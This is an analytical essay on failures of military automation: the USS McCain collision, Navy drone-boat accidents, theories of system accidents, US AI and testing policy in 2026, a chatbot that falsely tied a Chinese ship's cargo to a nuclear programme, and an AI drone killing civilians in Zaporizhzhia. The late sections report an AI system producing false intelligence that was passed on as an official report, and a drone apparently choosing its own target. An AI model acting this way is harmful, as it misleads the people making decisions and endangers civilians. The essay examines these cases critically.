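| 5:22:05 | 216° | Captain orders 10 knots; only the left shaft slows |
| 5:23:01 | 194° | Sailor at the rear steering station takes control |
| 5:23:15 | – | Steering returns to the bridge |
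| 5:23:27 | 183° | Rear station regains control; rudder then goes 33° left |
| 5:23:43 | 177° | Rudder to the right is stopping the turn |
| 5:23:58 | – | The tanker hits the McCain |

The ship turned only 12 degrees in about the first 80 seconds, then 22 degrees in the next minute. A rough calculation from its position, speed and early rate of turn suggests it would have crossed just ahead of the tanker if nobody had touched the throttles. Slowing down was a sensible response to a loss of steering, but slowing only one shaft helped put the ship in the tanker's way.

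Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. The indicator was correct, but he and his second-in-command were looking for a steering fault, which months of alarms had led them to expect, and nobody was checking how Mitchell carried out the speed order.

The helm and the rear station each had a big red button that took control of the steering. Many of the crew thought the button on the bridge sent control to the rear. Professional Mariner reports that nobody pressed the bridge button. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor did press it, seconds after the rear station had taken over, accidentally taking the steering back. The Singapore timeline supports their account, because it shows control returning to the bridge at about that moment. When the rear station regained control, the sailors there turned the rudder hard left. The Singapore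 investigators call this a steering test, while the NTSB calls it inadvertent.

The tanker's crew did not know about any of this. The McCain was not broadcasting its identity and position, and its crew did not announce the emergency by radio. The tanker's master called the destroyer at about 5:21 and got no answer. He assumed that a warship could pass safely ahead of him.

### Design, training and fatigue

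The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed backup mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy focused on the crew and charged Sanchez with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Jeffery Butler, the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the system, also pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He had received at most an hour's instruction on the system himself.

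The training was bad. Mitchell and the petty officer supervising the helm had come from a cruiser without the new system. The Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and speed in backup mode and did not mention the box that links the throttles, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The copy on the McCain was also three years out of date.

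The crew were also exhausted. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and Mitchell said he had not slept at all that night. Sanchez had rejected advice to bring extra sailors to the bridge because he wanted them to have another hour's rest. He was thinking of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which had collided with a merchant ship off Japan two months earlier, killing seven sailors. Some of its crew had reportedly been working 100-hour weeks.

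The Fitzgerald collided without having the new controls, and other destroyers had used them since 2011 without a major accident. Both facts count against blaming the design alone, but it may still have mattered a great deal on the McCain. Sailors who misunderstood the red button would have misused it even if they were rested, and the crew would probably not have lost the steering in this way, however tired they were, if the system had required Bordeaux to agree to the transfer.

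Better training might still have prevented the collision. The NTSB thought that immediately pressing the red button at the helm would have restored control and probably kept the ships from colliding. The design seems to be the better explanation for how the errors began, and poor training the better explanation for why the crew could not undo them. Fatigue probably made both problems worse, but nobody can say by how much.

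The NTSB criticised Sanchez's decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships. But splitting the work between two sailors was itself reasonable, and the Navy later ordered the captains of all destroyers with this system to do it.

### Putting the levers back

Navy crews surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, put the touch screens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). No Navy specification covered the layout of the bridge, so shipbuilders had a large say in it. A sailor who changed ships might have to relearn the job, because the controls varied even within a class. Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations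 of Ship Control Systems* quotes an officer who found nine variants in the McCain's class alone.

With levers, anybody on the bridge can see at a glance that the two throttles do not match. A Navy spokeswoman explained in Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* that a lock can also join them mechanically. This addresses Mitchell's error well, but it would not have shown Bordeaux who had the steering, so the simpler touch screens in the same upgrade matter too. Since 2018, captains have also had to certify that their crews know how to transfer control.

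The refit has been slow. In 2019 the Navy planned to fit levers and simpler screens to 32 existing destroyers over seven years. The first, USS Ramage, was due to get its levers in summer 2020 and first used them on sea trials at the end of a 13-month overhaul (Naval Surface Force Atlantic, *USS Ramage Holds Change of Command Ceremony*, 2021). In May 2023 sailors from the Fitzgerald were practising in a laboratory on controls their ship still lacked (Sullivan, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, 2023). The Navy had chosen the Ted Stevens as the first new destroyer to have the levers, and the shipyard delivered it in December 2025 (MarineLink, *HII Delivers Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to U.S. Navy*, 2025). The number of finished refits does not seem to be public.

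The Navy has begun to install different steering software, which it owns and first developed for aircraft carriers. The crew of USS Delbert D. Black, the first destroyer to receive it, trained on a full mock-up of the bridge where instructors could simulate faults (Ell, 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*). The instructors also wanted the sailors' opinions of the software. However, a rested crew in a laboratory will not make every mistake that a tired crew makes at five in the morning.

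### Accidents with drone boats

The Navy is also trying to build a fleet of uncrewed vessels that steer themselves or are steered remotely. Two of its tests in summer 2025 ended in accidents.

In June a drone boat flipped a support boat, apparently by accelerating suddenly while the support boat was towing it. The captain went into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help, according to a DefenseScoop report in the AI Incident Database.

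A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. Reuters reported in August that a second drone boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up over the drifting one.

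There is much less public evidence than for the McCain, and most of it comes from the video and about a dozen people who spoke to Reuters. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report, attributes both accidents to software faults and human error, including breaks in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The summary garbles other details, so I would not put much weight on it. But the July collision clearly involved more than a stalled engine, because the second boat did not avoid an obstacle in plain view and nobody stopped it in time. It is not clear what the Navy changed after either accident.

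Two accidents in trials cannot show whether drone boats collide more often than crewed ships, particularly since trials are meant to expose faults. Crewed ships also collide, as the carrier Harry S. Truman did with a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command found that the carrier's bridge team could have avoided the collision.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

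The clearest benefit of uncrewed vessels is that they have no sailors aboard who could be killed. When the tanker breached the McCain's hull, one sleeping compartment flooded in under a minute, and only two of the 12 people inside escaped. But an uncrewed vessel may still hit something with people on it, as in June 2025, when the person in danger was on the support boat.

An uncrewed boat has no tired helmsman, though the people supervising it remotely can be tired too. Two sailors at neighbouring consoles can lose track of who is steering, and a similar confusion can occur on an uncrewed boat if the remote operator assumes the software is in control while the software is set to follow the operator's commands. The operator may be less likely than a sailor aboard to notice the mistake, because the operator cannot feel the boat turn and the link may fail.

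A person or a program must also recognise that the boat is in trouble. A program that checked only for broken parts would have detected no fault in the McCain's steering. One that compared the ordered course with the actual one could have raised an alarm within the first minute, but only if its designers had anticipated the need for that check. Sailors can notice a problem that nobody anticipated, although the McCain's crew misdiagnosed the one they noticed.

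Having a crew does not guarantee an answer by radio. The McCain had 14 people on its bridge, but the tanker's master got no reply. An uncrewed vessel could broadcast its position continuously and switch on its warning lights as soon as it detected a fault, which might have helped the master more than silence did. It would be much harder for software to handle an unexpected question from another captain, or to explain a strange manoeuvre to the crew of a Chinese warship.

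After a collision, an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to repair the damage. The McCain's sailors spent nine hours plugging holes and pumping out water, and with help from other ships they got the destroyer into port. The Navy can accept losing a small drone boat, but a large uncrewed ship with the same hole in its side might well sink or drift into traffic before anyone reached it.

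## Why these systems failed: three explanations compared

After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers but took no action against anyone who bought or wrote the steering software. The official report on the Vincennes shootdown refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis, according to Jeffrey Ding's count in *Machine Failing*.

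Whether crews deserve most of the blame depends on why such systems fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen, however good the crew. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on "high reliability organisations" thought that good training and the right culture could keep dangerous systems safe. Ding thinks both schools begin their analysis too late, because designers make most of the decisions that matter for safety before a crew first switches a system on.

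### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see and designers did not foresee. Tight coupling leaves operators little time to work out what is happening. Either property is manageable without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake.

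Systems with both properties need contradictory kinds of management. Small faults spread quickly, so someone at the centre has to set strict procedures in advance. But the faults are unfamiliar, so people on the spot need freedom to improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. He called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning unavoidable, even if rare.

If Perrow is right, investigators should find coincidences that nobody could reasonably have predicted. The false alarm of November 1979 may be an example. According to an Air Force history that Ding cites, test data entered NORAD's computer just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The last block of real messages was numbered 001 and the first block of test data 002, so the computer presumably accepted the test data as the next block of real messages.

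La Porte, Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that ran hazardous technology with few accidents, such as the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They thought a good organisation could escape Perrow's dilemma by changing who holds authority as conditions change. Senior officers give orders in routine operations, but in an emergency whoever knows most decides, whatever their rank. These organisations also study small mistakes carefully and let experienced operators depart from procedure. On this theory, accidents should be most common among inexperienced crews and in organisations where people do not report problems.

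Much of this research covers non-combat flying, where, as Ding points out, safety did not have to compete with other goals. A carrier crew can stop landing aircraft when something looks wrong, but a Patriot crew that waits may be hit.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he concluded Perrow's theory explained the history better, even though no weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war. Some safeguards had created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. The bomber that crashed there in 1968 was flying this mission, and if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the explosion for an attack on the base.

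Sagan's evidence counts strongly against the idea that a good organisation can eliminate accidents, but it does not show that training and culture make little difference. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because its defenders can respond to decades without an accident by saying that one is still to come.

### Decisions made years earlier

Ding blames waterfall development, in which a contractor builds software in fixed stages and users test it only near the end. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before anyone writes code. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that users' participation in the Pentagon's information technology projects was often "too little and too late".

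According to Ding, this can cause accidents in three ways, one of which is confusing interfaces. Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Ding that an insect could land on an early Patriot control panel and change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

Leaving users out also lets flaws go undiscovered, because programmers may not know how crews will use a system. The Patriot's designers did not expect crews to leave the computer running for days, as they did in 1991.

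Even when users or testers find a flaw, it may by then be too expensive to fix. GAO found that the Army had gone ahead with producing an earlier version of the Patriot "even though test results identified major problems".

Ding thinks waterfall development survives partly because established contractors profit from it. They have close ties to officials and politicians, and they might lose work to competitors under a more flexible process. Many procurement officials also learned their jobs on waterfall projects.

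### How RCA built Aegis

RCA won the main Aegis contract in 1969. It worked under a Pentagon software standard that limited how much designers and users could revise the specifications together. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s, told Ding that the company would write a requirements document and send it to the Navy, and that Navy representatives would then come back for one meeting of a few hours.

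Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, so he was one of the few people on the project who had used such a system in combat. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He remembers screaming at his boss, "If you're not going to listen to me, why don't you fire me?"

Jaffe's managers had some good reasons to refuse the indicator. The display had little space, operators already had a lot to read, and the radar's vertical beam width could have made the calculation unreliable. But his supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe thought this was the real problem, because the officers advising RCA were senior project managers who had never operated this kind of system.

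After the Vincennes crew mistook a climbing airliner for a descending one, Admiral Crowe made much the same recommendation that Jaffe had made more than ten years earlier.

This is good evidence for Ding's theory, but the indicator might not have saved the airliner. If the ship's crew read another aircraft's figures, as Dotterway argued, the indicator would have shown that aircraft's descent and made the mistake more convincing. Ding also thinks Aegis should have alerted the crew that it had changed the track number, which would have been more useful in that case. RCA also had a former user on its staff, but its managers overruled him, so consulting more users might have achieved little unless those users had the power to insist.

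GAO published a critical report on the Pentagon's weapons testing three weeks after the shootdown. It had finished its interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown happened, so hindsight is unlikely to explain its findings. RCA tested Aegis at a site on land in New Jersey that could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one on ships. In tests at sea, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when other aircraft left. This gave them no practice in deciding whether they were under attack, which the Vincennes crew had to do.

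### Which theory fits the accidents

The table lists evidence for each theory from the American cases. Some of the entries are investigators' best explanations rather than established facts.

| Case | Unexpected interaction | Crew and organisation | Earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data seemed to continue live messages | Engineers ran tests on the live system | NORAD was refused a separate test computer |
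| Dhahran, 1991 | None obvious | Army gave crews only a vague warning | Designers assumed short running times |
| Tornado, 2003 | IFF lost power without a warning | Crew had learned to fire early and trust the system | Rules for recognising missiles were too broad |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Radars created a false track | Officer did not expect "ready" to mean "fire" | Automatic mode came from a nuclear-war system |
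| Vincennes, 1988 | Another aircraft received the airliner's old track number | Crew had a weak second opinion | Display lacked a climb indicator |
| McCain, 2017 | Throttles became unlinked during a handover | Sailors were tired and poorly trained | Backup mode let any station take the steering |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Radar, network and IFF problems coincided | Ships had trained little together | Aegis had IFF faults across the fleet |

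Almost every case contains some evidence for each theory, so counting cases will not show which theory explains the failures best. Ding acknowledges this overlap and therefore looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known flaw that more training could not have overcome.

He cites Dhahran as a failure that a better culture or structure in the Army could not have prevented. This seems wrong, because an organisation good at learning from small problems would have told the crew to restart the computer regularly. The Tornado is a better example, since testers had already found the flaw and the crew had very little time to notice the mistake. But the Army had also left the flaw out of its training, so the high reliability school can answer this example too.

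The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because few people would have predicted that two radars would together detect a missile that did not exist. The theory explains the McCain's touch screens much less well, because they conflicted with the Department of Defense's own design standards and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment.

The McCain collision is also a difficult case for the high reliability school, whose researchers count it as a strength when experienced operators bypass the normal procedure. The McCain's captain did this by steering in backup mode, which removed a safeguard.

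On the whole, Ding best explains why the systems had these flaws. He is less convincing when he plays down what crews could have done about them.

### The Kabul airlift

Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software organisation, which develops programs in short cycles and often has users test them. Kessel Run had replaced a project that Lockheed Martin won in 2006. Ten years into that project, its developers still had little contact with users.

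The airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights, more than the software could handle, so the software began to load only intermittently. Within 12 hours, Kessel Run's engineers had added computing capacity and fitted the missions into a more compact display. They tested the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers asked users what they needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that such a quick repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software at final delivery.

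That may be true, but Beachkofski was hardly a neutral judge. Fast repairs were also possible without iterative development. Raytheon had developed the Patriot by the waterfall method, yet in 1991 the Army released corrected software within five days of receiving the Israeli data. Kessel Run's bigger advantage may have been that its engineers could talk to the software's users and send them fixes immediately, without the transport delays of 1991.

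The stakes were also lower. A scheduling mistake could have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but nobody using the software had to decide within a minute whether to shoot.

Ding studied only four cases, all American, partly because he could not get comparable interviews and archives elsewhere. Three are failures, and the one success lasted 17 days. Waterfall development was also the normal way to build American military software for decades, so an investigator would probably find it behind an accident, but would also find it behind many systems that never had a serious one. A proper test would compare accident rates for similar systems built with and without it, and nobody seems to have done one.

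Aegis may eventually allow something like this comparison, because the Navy has been moving it towards more continuous development. The early evidence is mixed. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert report in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Navy updated Aegis software on ships at sea in 2024. In December of that year, the crew of the Gettysburg, whose IFF had been unreliable for weeks, shot down an American jet. It is not clear whether the ship had received any such update, and faster software development cannot fix a fault that a crew does not properly report.

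### Leveson's objection

Leveson thinks modern software developers have moved in the wrong direction. Some forms of iterative development, including those known as Agile, let programmers start building before anybody has specified what the software must do. Leveson doubts this is wise even for phone apps, and calls the claim that safety-critical software needs it "patently false". For nuclear command, she would allow only the most rigorous methods, prohibit AI, and replace software with simpler hardware wherever possible.

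Leveson's best evidence is the software that controlled the Space Shuttle in flight. NASA and its contractors wrote detailed requirements before writing any code, reviewed the code thoroughly and tested it under realistic conditions. The software was not perfect, but she reports that it had an extraordinarily low rate of errors in flight. NASA lost two shuttles, but software did not cause either loss.

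The Shuttle counts against the view that planning everything first makes software dangerous. It counts less against Ding's view that users need early influence, because NASA was the customer and kept firm control of the software instead of leaving it to the contractor that built the hardware. NASA also had advantages that most military projects lack, such as a narrow task and a willingness to put quality before cost.

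Citing Leveson, Ding accepts that continuous delivery without a full specification may be unsuitable for nuclear command. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if users help to write the specification. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) suggests they could do so by trying a prototype that the developer builds quickly with AI. The developer would work out the requirements from their reactions and then build the real system properly. The committee thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on the prototype itself, but expects iterative development to prevail as programmers use more AI, with people still reviewing the code.

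### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The theories lead to different advice. Perrow would simplify systems and build in more time to respond. He also thought some technologies, including nuclear weapons, were too dangerous to keep. The high reliability school would invest in experienced crews, realistic practice and a culture in which people report faults. Ding would involve users from the start and keep revising the software as users find problems.

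Recent American policy follows part of Ding's advice. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the forces to give operators AI and gather feedback "within days not years". He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

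But Hegseth requires officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification, where these hinder rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. The strategy requires measurements of speed, use and effect on missions, but none specifically of errors or accidents. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

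The argument for speed is serious, since the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran one day after the Scud hit. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But a flaw that testers miss becomes an operational risk as soon as a crew depends on the system.

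Iterative development probably needs more testing than waterfall, because every update can break something that used to work. These failures are especially hard to check for in machine learning, because reviewers cannot tell whether a neural network is safe by reading its code, as the National Academies committee notes. Replacing models within 30 days of a new release would also give crews little time to learn where each model fails, which is a major drawback from the high reliability point of view.

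The Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress set up this office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop work that was redundant or not required by law, which he estimated would save $300 million a year. The order left the office with 30 civilian posts. It previously had 126, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

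GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had partly recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the fall occurred because programmes had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because oversight had weakened. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports that the office had gaps in expertise on electronic warfare and oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. It also reports that GAO did not identify any undetected flaw that had reached troops.

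An independent office does not guarantee good tests, since this one already existed in 1988, when GAO found the Aegis tests so unrealistic. Still, a much smaller office seems unlikely to do better while software changes faster. Schmidt and colleagues think simulation and automated testing are not ready to make up for the lost staff. The Pentagon had to abandon its first design for a simulator to test the F-35 fighter and start again. By the time the simulator worked, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, which made the faults it revealed more expensive to fix. Guertin ran the testing office until 2023 and may be inclined to defend it, but the F-35 example closely fits Ding's argument about flaws that people find too late.

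In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers in early planning, testing in repeated cycles and consulting users throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The only one it rejected would have required the Navy to make formal agreements for getting users' feedback during testing, according to GAO. The Navy had fielded both the Aegis displays and the McCain's touch screens.

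By August 2026 the testing office had removed its reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Ding cited one of these annual reports when he examined whether the Navy was consulting sailors about the redesign of the McCain's controls.

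## AI errors in military operations in 2026

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026). No other publicly known AI error seems to have brought American and Chinese forces so close to a confrontation, but the account relies entirely on anonymous sources.

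In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, though nobody has shown that AI contributed to the strike. In July a Russian drone equipped with AI killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia after apparently picking its own target.

### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst who asked the chatbot worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. The command's Pacific branch, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's report, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

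The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

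CNN had more sources for some of these claims than for others. The table takes its source counts from 聯合新聞網's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件*, a Taiwanese summary of CNN's report.

| Claim | People who told CNN |
|---|---|
| US forces were moving to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
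| The intelligence report "almost started a war" | One |

Some retellings made stronger claims than CNN's report. Ynetnews attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* refers in its introduction to "nuclear arms on board", but CNN's sources mentioned only components.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP either. No official confirmation or denial seems to be public. Four people agree on the outline, so something like this probably happened. But they may have had reasons to make it sound dramatic, for example if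 they wanted the military to adopt AI more slowly, and no outsider can check the details.

### What CNN could not establish

CNN could not find out whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The chatbot used classified databases, which suggests it was on a government network. Otherwise, the analyst gave secret material to a commercial chatbot, which would itself have been a serious breach. A former senior official told CNN that most of the government's internal tools are repackaged commercial products, so knowing which kind the analyst used may not help much to explain the error.

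It would help to know what the ship was carrying. If it was industrial equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, the chatbot made a bad judgement that a hurried analyst might also have made. If it was furniture, say, the chatbot invented the nuclear connection. Both would count as hallucinations, but an expert on nuclear equipment would be best placed to catch the first, while anyone who read the manifest could catch the second. One source called the report "entirely false", which suggests invention but does not prove it.

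Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none.

It is also unclear how close the boarding was. CNN's sources did not say whether anyone had given the final order or whose approval it needed. The aircraft may have been supporting an imminent boarding or only watching the ship, so "shortly before" the operation could mean minutes or many hours.

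The claim about a war is even weaker. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems right. But a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing, and the boarding party would presumably soon have found no nuclear components aboard.

### Why the format of the report mattered

The error began with the chatbot's answer, and the analyst was the first person who could have caught it. It is unclear whether the analyst checked the answer against the manifest, or whether anyone else reviewed the report before it went out. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too much, a form of automation bias.

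The analyst's second use of AI probably made the existing false statement more dangerous, though it may not have added any new ones. When people wrote every intelligence report, a document in the standard format was some evidence that a trained person had worked through the material. A chatbot can produce the same format and cautious professional language in seconds, whether or not anyone has done that work. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) makes a similar point about the authority that the familiar format gave the mistake.

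The report also seems not to have disclosed that the analyst had used AI, because officials discovered this only when they looked into it. The original intelligence came from a Pacific headquarters, while the ship was in Central Command's area. If Central Command was planning the operation, its officers were relying on a document from another part of the military and may not have known whom to ask about it.

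The mixture of sources could have misled them further. Readers tend to trust a conclusion more if public records and intercepted signals both support it, but a chatbot can take a fragment from each and produce a claim that neither supports. In the 2003 shootdown of the Navy F/A-18, the second Patriot battery's report looked like confirmation, although its radar may have helped create the false track. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the ship episode by recommending the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. To do that here, an officer would have had to check each source directly instead of relying on the chatbot's combination of them.

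Officials eventually did something like this, and it worked. They had two advantages over the Patriot crews. They had more than a minute to think, because a ship moves slowly and a boarding takes time to prepare. And the underlying intelligence still existed, so somebody with access could compare the report with it.

CNN's sources did not explain what prompted the check, so it is unclear how much the outcome depended on luck. If commanders always review the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked as intended, though very late. Chance played a much larger role if one officer just happened to be curious.

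A routine late check would in any case be a poor substitute for catching errors before reports go out. The Pentagon has announced that more than 1.3 million people used its general AI service, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Suppose there were 20 million prompts, and that one in 100,000 led somebody to put a false statement into an official document. That would produce

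20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200

such documents in five months. The error rate is invented, and most prompts probably have nothing to do with intelligence. Still, with so many users, even rare mistakes would give officials many chances to miss one. One of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations had happened before.

Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require systems to be traceable. A traceable report would show which statements came from a chatbot and link each one to the original evidence. But officials told CNN that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Labelling text as AI-generated would probably not be enough, since readers would soon get used to seeing the label on almost everything.

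### Reactions in Washington and China

Within two days of CNN's report, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. All three hold senior positions on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that no AI-generated errors appear in intelligence that could prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary".

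The senators' letter does not confirm CNN's account. It cites only "a public report" and refers to a "potential" hallucination, although Warner, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may have been able to ask for classified information about the episode. The senators were also criticising the administration's whole approach to AI, including its decision to revoke an earlier national security memorandum. An inspector general with the chatbot's records and the original manifest could answer most of the open questions.

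On 20 September, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published a mild response, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. It quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two governments to set up ways of stopping technical failures from turning into security crises. Shen thinks they could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The article is not an official statement, though a state newspaper would be unlikely to take a line the government strongly opposed. It is not clear whether Beijing knew about the planned boarding before CNN reported it.

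### The school in Minab

The senators also wanted an investigation of the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Arab News reports that the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

The reported findings of the official investigation concern old data and poor communication. According to the Los Angeles Times, investigators identified two central failures: somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information with each other. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises these findings, the note identified the site as a school.

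CNN's earlier reporting was more critical of the commanders. According to the news agency Report, in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN's sources said that the preliminary findings pointed to outdated information in the preparation of the target list, and that commanders had ignored a warning about how old the intelligence was. Better-connected systems might have brought a missed note to somebody's attention, but they would not have helped if commanders had read the warning and gone ahead anyway. The two accounts may describe the same warning, or there may have been more than one.

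This evidence does not establish that AI played a part in the strike, and the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data but did not name them. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the military used AI on a large scale to select targets in this war. An AI system could therefore plausibly have handled the school's record, but that would not show that the system caused the mistake.

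The reported failures could explain the strike even if no AI was involved. If a database lists a school as a military site, an officer working by hand can select it as easily as a program can. In the ship episode, by contrast, the chatbot produced the false claim.

AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. Cooper said that the tools did in seconds what once took hours or days. If officers have to approve targets much faster, they have less time to find an old note or question the date of a photograph. Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decision, but this is little protection if they see the same outdated information as the software. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one person familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how human involvement would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

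The same technology might also have prevented the strike by searching every database for notes about each target and finding the analyst's warning, if the databases had been connected. It is premature to cite Minab as an AI accident, or as an accident that more AI would have prevented, until investigators publish what the software did.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The physical evidence about the Russian drone is much better. On 6 July it flew into Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drone missed its apparent target and struck the side of an apartment block, where the blast caught people who had taken shelter. Three of them died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, who was a student aged 19, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

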